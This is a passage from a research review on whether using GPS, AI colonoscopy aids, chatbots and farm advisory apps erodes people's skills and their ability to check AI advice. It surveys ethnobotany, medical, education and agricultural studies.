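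Studies that compare other communities at two dates have had mixed results. Godoy and colleagues describe a test in a Maya village in Mexico, where researchers in 1999 took children along a trail that an earlier researcher had used in 1968. The children could name the plants as well as children had three decades before. *Wild edible plants traditionally collected and used in southern Yemen* found a decline among the young. In the first survey, which ended in 1992, young people knew about as much as their elders. By 2016, people over 60 still knew the plants well, but many young people forgot or confused the plants' names. Inexperience can't easily explain that gap, because young people in the earlier survey were just as inexperienced.

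### What 92 studies add up to

The most cited evidence of a worldwide decline is *Global trends of local ecological knowledge and future implications* (Aswani, Lemahieu and Sauer, 2018), a review of 92 papers, mostly about plants, from 50 countries. It found that 77 percent of the papers reported a loss of knowledge, about 14 percent reported that knowledge had persisted or changed without loss, and the rest were unclear.

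Only five of the 92 papers compared data from two dates. Almost half attributed the change they reported to a gap between generations, with elders knowing more, but the reviewers acknowledge that younger people's inexperience alone can produce this pattern. The reviewers also searched for papers using words such as "loss", "decline" and "erosion", and only a few such as "persistence" and "increase", which may have tilted the sample toward loss. The 77 percent therefore reflects what researchers concluded, not the share of communities that are losing knowledge.

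Aswani and colleagues also estimate how fast knowledge is disappearing. They put the Tsimane' figure at 2.2 percent a year and cite 1.9 percent for the Solomon Islands, where people were forgetting traditional names for fish. They calculate that at a steady 2 percent a year, today's local knowledge would be "entirely transformed" by 2066. But two communities are far too few for a global forecast, as Aswani and colleagues partly concede, and the Solomon Islands figure leaves out new names that people had invented.

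Even a decline measured at two dates may not be a steady trend. Godoy and colleagues cite a Brazilian study that tested 49 adults in 2017 and again in 2019. The researchers had expected knowledge of the most important medicinal plants to stay the same, but it changed noticeably in two years.

### Satellite navigation on the sea ice

None of these surveys isolates the effect of a tool that gives advice. Aporta and Higgs (2005) come closer in *Satellite Culture*, a study of Inuit hunters who had begun using GPS receivers in Igloolik, an island settlement in the Canadian Arctic. A GPS receiver works much like an AI advisor because it proposes a course and the hunter decides whether to follow it.

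Claudio Aporta's doctoral thesis, *Old Routes, New Trails* (2003), includes an earlier version of the study as a chapter and explains how hunters find their way without maps. They watch currents, animals and the shape of the horizon. Above all they use snowdrifts, because the prevailing wind carves one kind of drift that always points west-northwest. In *Inuit Orienting*, Aporta describes a hunter who went looking for seven fox traps his uncle had set 25 years earlier across 20 square kilometres of flat land. Although the hunter hadn't seen the traps since and they lay under thick snow, he found all seven in about two hours.

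GPS reached Igloolik in the mid-1990s, and by 1998 about 40 hunters owned a receiver. It was most useful in fog, which hides every landmark, and on summer walrus hunts, when a straight course home saves fuel. Hunters who had grown up on the land mostly didn't use it. Other experienced hunters used it as a supplement, and younger ones with less knowledge relied on it more.

GPS and indigenous knowledge worked well together when the people using them were skilled. George Qulaut, an experienced hunter, recalled coming home to Igloolik by boat in thick fog. His brother-in-law's GPS showed exactly where Igloolik was. His uncle, an elder, agreed with the reading but insisted on following the coast because he expected floating ice on the direct course. Qulaut thought both were right, though it took the elder's knowledge to recognize that the direct course was a bad route.

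O'Connor's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* retells a similar story about a rescue in which the searchers wanted to follow a GPS course. An elder named Alianakuluk knew it led into rough ridges of ice and possibly to the edge of the solid ice, so he took over and steered by the snowdrifts. Travellers who couldn't judge the ice would have had no reason to reject the course.

The receiver can also fail. Aporta reports that in winter its screen freezes within seconds and hunters have to keep the batteries warm under their clothes. When the device stops working, a hunter who can read snowdrifts can keep going, but one who can't may have to call for help. Even calling for help takes some knowledge. Aporta's *From map to horizon; from trail to journey* (2005) describes young travellers who got lost or stranded and could not tell experienced Inuit over the radio where they were,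 because they didn't know the place names, trails and wind directions that the others would have understood.

### Did the GPS cause the loss?

Aporta met a 17-year-old in Igloolik whose father had sent him to fetch a broken snowmobile. The father gave directions using place names and winds, and the boy searched all afternoon without finding it. Aporta, who had recorded the spot with a GPS, printed him a map, and the next day the boy went straight there. The boy already lacked the knowledge to follow his father's directions, and the GPS made up for it.

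The timing also suggests that other causes came first. Igloolik's Inuit had been moving into a permanent settlement since around 1959, more than 30 years before GPS. Children spent their days at school, adults took jobs, and hunting had to fit into weekends. Snowmobiles replaced dog teams, which had been slow and quiet enough for older hunters to teach along the way. By the mid-1990s, people in Igloolik were worried that young hunters relied too much on machines. There were several fatal and near-fatal accidents, but the study gives no count of those involving a GPS.

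Nobody tested the hunters' wayfinding before and after they got GPS receivers. Aporta and Higgs leave open whether GPS has strengthened or weakened the old methods. GPS could plausibly worsen the loss of these methods by giving young hunters less reason to ask an elder, but their interviews can't establish how much.

Other studies also blame changes in how people live more often than tools alone. The global review could not separate the two because its "modernization" category, named as a cause in 40 percent of the papers, combined new technology with urban growth and modern health services. Markets (36 percent) and formal schooling (32 percent) were also often named.

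The effects of schools and markets on indigenous knowledge vary. Among the Tsimane', people with more schooling knew only slightly less about plants. Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García note that missionaries had set up schools that taught in the Tsimane' language, with Tsimane' teachers and local examples. Paid work was associated with less plant knowledge only when it took people away from their surroundings and culture. Aswani and colleagues cite a region of Tanzania where people kept up their knowledge of medicinal plants because they could sell the plants.

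A community can lose knowledge of wild plants even if it keeps its language. *When minority language persistence is not enough* reports on a community in the Italian Alps that still speaks Mòcheno, a minority language. In the early 1980s, researchers recorded 23 genera of wild herbs that people there knew or used. In 2025, researchers found only eight.

The clearest case of outside tools replacing local knowledge is Doñana, in south-western Spain. In the 1960s, many farmers there gave up vines, olives and cereals for new crops such as strawberries, which they didn't know how to grow. Pesticides and pumped groundwater made traditional pest prevention and drought-resistant crops seem unnecessary, and farmers came to depend on outside experts. Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García report that knowledge of farming practices was about 40 percent lower among the young than among the old, and call the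 process deskilling. But they again compare generations at one date. The farmers were also competing in world markets and had lost access to land inside a new national park, so we can't tell how much knowledge would have survived if only the pesticides and pumps had arrived.

Outside advice can also add to what people know. *Renegotiating situativity* found that people in another Alpine valley widely used lemon balm, dandelion and bilberry or its relatives, none of which their predecessors had gathered 40 years earlier. Popular herbal books may have spread their use.

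### Does it matter which facts survive?

Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García think researchers worry too much about people forgetting particular facts. Knowledge that suited one way of life may be no use in another, and people replace it. They argue that researchers should instead ask whether a society can still produce, test and pass on knowledge. On this view, the Tsimane' are doing fairly well because they still live off the forest and are learning new things about building materials, even though Reyes-García's own surveys show them forgetting medicinal plants. Doñana's farmers are doing worse because they lost the land and independence they needed to experiment.

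This is close to Stone's idea that deskilling is a breakdown in learning, and it seems the better standard for judging whether people can check advice. A farmer who has forgotten her grandmother's remedies but still tries new seed on a small plot is better able to check advice than one who remembers every remedy and tests nothing.

Nobody has directly measured a community's ability to produce new knowledge. Researchers infer it from what people produce, and by the time a community stops producing new knowledge, the ability may be long gone. Old facts can also be hard to replace. It would be dangerous for an Inuit hunter to work out by experiment which routes across the ice have been safe for generations.

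### Knowledge that needs a teacher

Most studies test individuals and average their scores, which can hide the loss of a few experts. In a hypothetical village of 100 adults, 98 know the same 20 medicinal plants, and two healers know those and 40 more. The average is 20.8 plants per adult. If the healers die without teaching anyone, the average falls by 4 percent, to 20, but the number of plants that anyone in the village knows falls from 60 to 20.

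The Tsimane' once had shamans, most of them men. Missionaries discouraged them, and according to the working paper by Godoy and colleagues, the shamans have since disappeared. A survey that began decades later could not have recorded what the shamans knew.

Practice can often restore a skill that one person has let lapse, but it can't restore a community's shared knowledge once nobody remembers it. A young hunter in Igloolik could become good at reading snow by spending years on the ice, but he would still need someone to tell him the names that other hunters use for the hills.

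Learners also need occasions to be taught. Aporta describes older hunters quizzing boys during tea breaks on the trail by asking them to point towards places they can't see. *Ethnobotanical Knowledge Acquisition Among Tsimane' Children* tested 59 children and 39 of their parents and found that children's knowledge of plants depended more on their mothers than on their fathers. If mothers took jobs in town, their children might learn less even while the mothers' own test scores stayed the same for years.

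People may not notice this loss of knowledge. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* applies an idea from fisheries science, that each generation takes the conditions of its own youth as normal. Balinese farmers could ask for their water temples back because they remembered how well the temples had worked, but their grandchildren might not have known what to ask for.

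People in Igloolik have tried to bring traditional knowledge back into use. Since 1986 an oral history project has recorded hundreds of interviews with elders. The local research centre also included traditional knowledge in its GPS courses, hoping that young people's enthusiasm for GPS would lead them to older methods. Aporta and Higgs's chapter reports some signs of renewed interest, but nobody formally evaluated the courses. Later, Aporta helped produce a CD-ROM for schools with maps, photographs and elders' descriptions of routes. Its makers hoped it would encourage students to talk to elders and go out on the land, rather than replace travelling, so they included exercises that brought elders into the classroom.

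*Traditional knowledge hiding in plain sight* (Paniagua Zambrana, Bussmann and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence of revival among the Chácobo, another people of the Bolivian Amazon. Researchers had expected traditional uses of plants to have almost vanished. Villagers, several of whom co-wrote the paper, carried out the interviews. The generation who were adolescents under missionary rule knew less, but younger people were recovering the knowledge. The recovery was incomplete. Most Chácobo could name the traditional tools and household objects, but only the older generation still knew how to make them.

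## Do people who work with AI get worse at working without it?

Doctors' skills are easier to track than those of Igloolik's hunters, because clinics record what doctors find in each examination. In late 2021, four clinics in Poland began using AI for colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the video in real time, and the doctor decides whether to act on each mark.

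### Nineteen doctors in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors at these clinics found adenomas without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

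The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. In about three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). In the three months afterwards, the figure for examinations they did without AI was 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The fall could matter to patients, since doctors who find more adenomas tend to prevent more cancers.

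On days when the AI was on, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3 percent). This rate was slightly higher than on days when it was off, though the difference could easily be due to chance. It was lower than the 28.4 percent they had achieved before they had any AI.

This is odd because AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without it. If the Polish doctors had kept their skill and the AI had helped as much as usual, their detection rate with AI should have risen well above 28.4 percent. Either they were searching less well even with AI, or their patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

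Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation. They add that in many trials, the same doctors may work both with and without AI. If using AI makes them worse when they work without it, those trials exaggerate its benefit. Zhou replies that judging this requires checking, for each trial, whether the doctors working without AI had been using it at other times.

### What else could explain the fall?

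Patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was at least 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was introduced. But splitting patients at 60 ignores age differences within each group, such as between a patient of 61 and one of 80.

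Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Those extra patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways nobody recorded. Zhou thinks the adjustments probably did not remove all such differences.

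The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. A doctor who hurries will miss more, even if their skill hasn't declined.

The fall was also uneven. Among the five women, the share of examinations in which they found adenomas fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later examinations, 26 of them by the women. So about two thirds of the shortfall comes from five people, whose results may have been unusually good in the autumn or unusually bad in the winter.

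Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that neither the total number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the total still fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination, about the same proportion as the main measure. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance because the total varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the confidence interval runs from roughly 50% fewer to 50% more, and the study could not have detected a fall of a fifth. It therefore can't show whether the doctors were missing more of the dangerous growths.

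### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI help become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That would be a change in effort or attention rather than skill, and it might disappear soon after they stopped using AI.

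An experiment that tracked doctors' eyes during colonoscopy found that their gaze travelled less when the AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two doctors who wrote to the journal, think this means that doctors look for the AI's marks when they should be looking for polyps. In another letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) are less worried. They think doctors may spend less time scanning each frame and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals maintain the skills doctors need when the AI fails, for instance by scheduling practice without it. Nobody measured whether the doctors in the Polish study redirected their attention this way, but if they did, it produced no visible benefit on the days they used AI.

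Inattention can be as harmful as forgetting when someone is checking an AI advisor. In colonoscopy, the AI can leave a growth unmarked, and the doctor will catch it only by searching as carefully as if the AI were off. The fall in unaided detection is therefore worrying for oversight, whatever its cause. But the researchers did not record how often doctors found growths the AI had missed.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

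### Norway and Japan

One such trial appeared in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. They expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep their improvement after losing it.

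That did not happen, but the doctors did not get worse either. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with the AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before.

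The trial can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning during their roughly two years in the trial, and that progress could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The AI had not measurably helped the experienced doctors. If they mostly ignored it, as they may have, they had no reason to lose skill because of it.

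Pedersen and colleagues suggest how to reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so perhaps the effect wears off once doctors stop using AI.

Evidence from Japan counts against this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. The study covered 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026), who, like the Polish doctors, worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Over three years, their detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of examinations before the hospital introduced AI kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

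Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, and nobody assigned patients to rooms at random. The researchers dealt with this by matching similar patients, which left 4,712 examinations. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors still found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI (31 against 16). They suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura argues that the cancers were about two centimetres across on average, too large for AI to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching had missed. That is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it also makes the study's other comparisons less trustworthy.

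No study has replicated the Polish result, and the two later studies make a large, lasting loss less likely over a similar period. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or a weak design that still needs testing. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that researchers need more studies to confirm the effect.

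### Accountants and pilots

Older kinds of automation give some idea of what happens over longer periods. In a 2018 study described by Lenharo, Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When the accountants lost the system, they turned out to have forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

These people once knew their work, so this is deskilling in the literal sense. But the software was not AI, and it did the job itself, whereas an AI advisor would only make a recommendation. Someone who has to accept or reject advice should get at least a little more practice than someone who watches a machine do the task. A case study of one group also can't show how common such forgetting is.

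Airline pilots also work with automation for most of their careers. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Margondai and colleagues call this the best-established template for what automation does to skill.

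Pilots need those weaker skills to notice when the autopilot is doing something wrong. If the pattern holds elsewhere, occasionally testing whether people can still do the physical part of a job would be falsely reassuring. A farmer might still mix and spray a pesticide correctly but no longer be able to tell whether her maize needs it.

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots once, so they couldn't compare the pilots' skills with their earlier skills. Other researchers have found that manual flying also suffers. Budzyń and his co-authors cite one such study in their reply to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues.

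### Engineers learning something new

Beginners have no old skill to fall back on, so never-skilling may be the greater risk for them. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) tested for this in 52 software engineers who could already program but were new to the code library the task required. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

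Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the experiment, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. Using AI saved little time. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the engineers without AI ran into more errors specific to the new library, which apparently helped them understand it. An engineer who has fixed a mistake will probably recognize it next time, and the AI group had fewer mistakes to learn from.

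This is among the most direct evidence that using an AI system can stop people from learning to check it, since a programmer who reviews AI-written code has to find its faults. But Shen and Tamkin tested people immediately after one short task, and did not ask them to accept or reject the AI's recommendations. The experiment was also small, with 26 people in each group. The groups differed by 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.2 (small) to 1.3 (very large).

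Experienced workers are often beginners at some part of their job. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes this point about doctors, who may have decades of practice and still know little about an unusual illness. A good maize farmer is in the same position when a new caterpillar arrives. She may never learn to recognize it if her phone identifies it for her from the first day.

### Better practice, worse exams

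Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a much larger experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. Some practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used the same model, instructed to give hints rather than solutions. A third group had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, reports that pupils with the plain chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17 percent worse in the exam. Pupils with the guided tutor did 127 percent better in practice and about the same in the exam. If pupils without AI averaged 40 points in each, those with the plain chatbot would have averaged about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam, and those with the guided tutor about 91 and 40.

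Judged by practice scores alone, both tools seemed to work very well. The guided tutor appeared to prevent the harm, but even the pupils whose practice scores more than doubled did not clearly learn more than those who had no AI.

The fraction experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* had a similar result. After losing access to the assistant, people who had used it solved 57 percent of the remaining problems, while the comparison group solved 74 percent. Part of that gap was an unintended effect of the study's design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The rule therefore removed weaker participants from the comparison group but kept them in the AI group.

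In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers gave everyone a short test before the AI appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap was smaller, at 71 percent against 77 percent, but still statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 percent against 89 percent.

These sessions lasted around 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget fractions. Presumably some people in the AI group had missed the practice that the others got, and some had stopped trying. The AI group skipped more of the final problems in all three experiments, although the difference in the second could be due to chance. The Polish doctors might likewise have kept their knowledge but found searching without AI more tedious than before.

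It is unclear how long such effects last. The fraction and reading tests came immediately after people lost the AI. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui (2025) with a longer gap, in which 120 students studied either with a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

### People who kept their gains

The best evidence on the other side comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

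When the system went down, the agents kept some of their gains in speed, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. If they had merely been copying them, they should have fallen back to their old speed or below it. The outages are a useful test because they happened during real work and the agents could not prepare for them.

But speed is a limited measure of skill. An agent can learn from an AI system to handle refunds quickly and still not notice when the system gets the refund policy wrong. The most skilled agents gained little speed from the assistant, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

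Some students learn from AI too. Fan describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had used an AI assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, and most of that advantage remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain ideas gained the most, while the gains of those who had asked it to write text disappeared once they could no longer use it.

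Some results from medical training are also encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it, but it compared only six people. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised closing a kidney wound with a surgical robot, some with AI guidance based on experts' movements. The guided trainees also did better than the others in tests without the guidance.

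Older tools give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But pupils using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can do that for them too.

### Why do the results differ?

The most popular explanation, which fits much of the evidence, is that people learn from whatever part of the thinking they do themselves. Pupils with the guided tutor still had to solve the problems, and they did no worse in the exam. In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Fan also describes a trial with 968 participants in which people practised comforting others while the AI assessed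 and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

Yet this is still a hypothesis. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different versions of an AI tool, but as Fan points out, nobody has randomly assigned how much thinking they do with it. People who ask for hints may already be keener to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of competitive programmers, has the same limitation. Programmers who seemed to use AI in place of practice improved less than others, but this was not true of those who seemed to use it alongside practice. Yao also had to infer who was using AI from the way they practised.

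Requiring more effort from students does not always help, either. Fan's review also includes a semester-long trial in which students who got direct advice on their work had about three times the odds of revising it as students who got only questions to reflect on. Many beginners did not know how to use the questions.

A second hypothesis is that people keep learning if they soon see the results of following the advice. A support agent finds out within minutes whether a suggested reply solved the customer's problem, while a doctor who overlooks an adenoma may not find out for years. This would explain why the agents learned and the doctors didn't, but so would many other differences between the two jobs, and none of these experiments varied only how soon people saw the results.

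Revising the AI's answer before using it may also help. The support agents could edit each suggestion, which at least gave them a reason to read it, while someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem has no such reason. Nobody has tested this separately either. An experiment could give everyone the same assistant, require a random half to rewrite its answers in their own words, and test all participants without it a month later.

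If these hypotheses are right, farmers learn little from an AI advisor that names the pest in a photograph. The AI makes the diagnosis, the farmer has nothing to edit, and it may be weeks before the farmer can tell from the crop whether the advice was good.

None of the studies below measured both a hit rate and a false rejection rate after people had come to rely on a tool, which is the gap that matters most for oversight. Two included tasks that come close to measuring both.

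| Study | Who | Exposure and timing | Result without the tool | Tested catching errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | 3 months, with AI on some days | Found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors, 7 of them less experienced | Usually about 100 examinations or more with AI, then none | No significant change in finding polyps of 5 mm or more | No |
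| Okumura and colleagues | 53 doctors | 3 years, with AI in half the rooms | Detection did not decline | No |
| Rinta-Kahila's team | Accountants | More than 10 years | Had forgotten several routine tasks | No |
| Casner and colleagues | 16 airline pilots | Careers in automated cockpits | Hand-flying mostly intact, reasoning about the flight weaker | Partly: recognizing failed instruments |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers | One task of about 25 minutes, quiz straight after | 50% on the quiz, against 67% without AI | Partly: finding faults in code, but not judging AI advice |
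| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Mathematics practice, then an exam | 17% worse after the plain chatbot, no clear difference after the guided tutor | No |
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | 1,222 people recruited online | 10 to 15 minutes, test straight after | Solved fewer problems in all three experiments | No |
| Barcaui | 120 students | Test 45 days after studying | 11 percentage points lower | No |
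| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | Tests soon after and a week later | 0.27 standard deviations higher, mostly lasting a week | No |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents | Months of use, interrupted by outages | Kept some of their gains | No |

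## What is known about farmers who use AI advisors?

Many farmers already use AI advisors, especially in India and Kenya. Most published figures are counts of downloads and questions, which measure how widely a service has spread but not what its users have learned or forgotten.

Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that Farmer.Chat had more than a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil in February 2026, up from about 15,000 in 2024. A month later, Cserep (2026), in *AI for agriculture*, reported over a million downloads and more than ten million questions, or only about ten per download. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* (ten lakh is a million) dates the million-user mark to August, so the counts probably cover different countries or define a user differently. The article also gives low cost as a reason for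 the growth. The app costs 33 rupees per farmer a year, about a hundredth of the cost of in-person advice.

The Indian central government's chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, had answered more than 9.3 million questions in 11 languages by December 2025, according to the government's press office, PIB. A newer government platform, Bharat-VISTAAR, had served over 300,000 farmers and handled 7.2 million questions by the middle of 2026, according to Indiagri. Farmers can also describe a problem aloud to the platform's voice assistant (Indian Cooperative, *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice*, 2026). Bharat-VISTAAR covers market prices, weather and 18 government schemes as well as pests, so its question total doesn't show how often farmers ask for a diagnosis.

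Some Indian states have built their own AI advisors with World Bank support. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports over 3 million downloads in a few months for MahaVISTAAR-AI, a chatbot in Maharashtra. Kerala is still introducing KATHIR, which will diagnose crop diseases from photographs. KATHIR already holds government data on more than 3 million farmers, but this number doesn't measure how many use its advice.

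Farmer.Chat was also one of five pilots in the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform, which the Gates Foundation funded in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The other pilots included a telephone service and a WhatsApp chatbot. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) explains how the pilots work and where they go wrong.

The AI advice that reaches the most farmers in India is a forecast of when the monsoon will arrive, which the government texted to 38.8 million farmers in 2025. Between 31 and 52 percent of those surveyed said they had changed their sowing or land preparation as a result. Farmers can't check the forecast when they receive it, but a few weeks later they can see whether the rain came when predicted, which is easier than checking most of a chatbot's answers.

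### From a voice note to an answer

Collis and colleagues use an imaginary question to explain the design that Farmer.Chat shares with the other pilots. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, waiting for late rains, asks aloud in Swahili when she should plant.

Speech recognition software first turns a farmer's recording into text. In Hindi, it sometimes transcribed "mushroom" as the word for mosquitoes, and the search then returned an irrelevant answer. A second program translates the text into English, and it translated some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy as "money".

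A farmer who asks about mushrooms will probably notice if the answer is about mosquitoes. She is less likely to notice if the software mishears the name of a maize variety and gives her sensible advice about a different one.

Smaller languages are harder to support. Three of the organizations in the pilots collected recordings from more than 500 farmers to build speech recognition for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. The recognition software transcribed speech well, but other software lost much of the meaning when it translated the transcripts. One likely reason is that the programs wrote the accents on Gikuyu vowels differently.

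Next, Farmer.Chat classifies the farmer's question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and requests the forecast from an outside service. It also rewrites the question using the earlier conversation. If it uses the wrong location or a false assumption about her field, she will find out only if the answer states that location or assumption.

The system then searches its library for relevant passages, such as a planting calendar for beans. Singh and colleagues tested this step on more than 1,000 questions in 2024 and found that an average of 71 percent of the statements drawn from the retrieved passages were relevant. In one example, the system confused bacterial blight with late blight of coffee. A farmer who can't tell the two diseases apart would have no reason to doubt the answer.

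Finally, a language model writes a reply from the passages and the forecast, and other programs translate it into Swahili and read it aloud. The farmer hears the reply five to eight seconds after asking. She doesn't hear the English version of her question or the passages the search found, although the developers can look these up later.

MahaVISTAAR-AI shows farmers where its information comes from, which, according to the World Bank, lets them know they can trust it. Singh and colleagues found that Kenyan users trusted answers more when they knew the source was the Ministry of Agriculture or a similar body. But even excellent guidance from a ministry may be about a different blight from the one on a farmer's crop, and knowing the source doesn't help the farmer notice this.

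### How accurate are the answers?

The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) describes an early study from 2023 in *Nature Food* that looked at whether chatbots could put scientific knowledge into simpler terms for farmers and extension agents. Researchers tried ChatGPT on technical advice for cassava growers in Nigeria and emphasized its shortcomings. Models have improved a great deal since then.

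In 2024, Singh and colleagues scored answers from the chatbot Farmer.Chat on "faithfulness", which measures whether the statements in an answer agree with the passages that the search retrieved. Nearly 80 percent of answers scored high and about 10 percent scored low. If a leaflet in the library gives an outdated dose and the chatbot repeats it exactly, the answer gets a perfect score. On a separate measure of whether answers addressed the question, 67 percent scored high and 18 percent scored low.

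A language model did this scoring, though Singh and colleagues checked its scores against human judgments. The figures also come from a system built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By February 2026 Digital Green was fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini, a small model, partly to keep costs down. A farmer may get answers from a model much weaker than the best available, so neither the old scores nor the newest models' results measure the accuracy of the advice she receives.

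In a newer test, Collis and colleagues worked with agronomists in Kenya and India to assemble 114 questions with reference answers. Some of the questions came from nearly 29,000 that farmers had asked during the pilots. The agronomists then rated whether several language models' answers were correct, complete, relevant, practical and easy to understand. They rated all the models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them.

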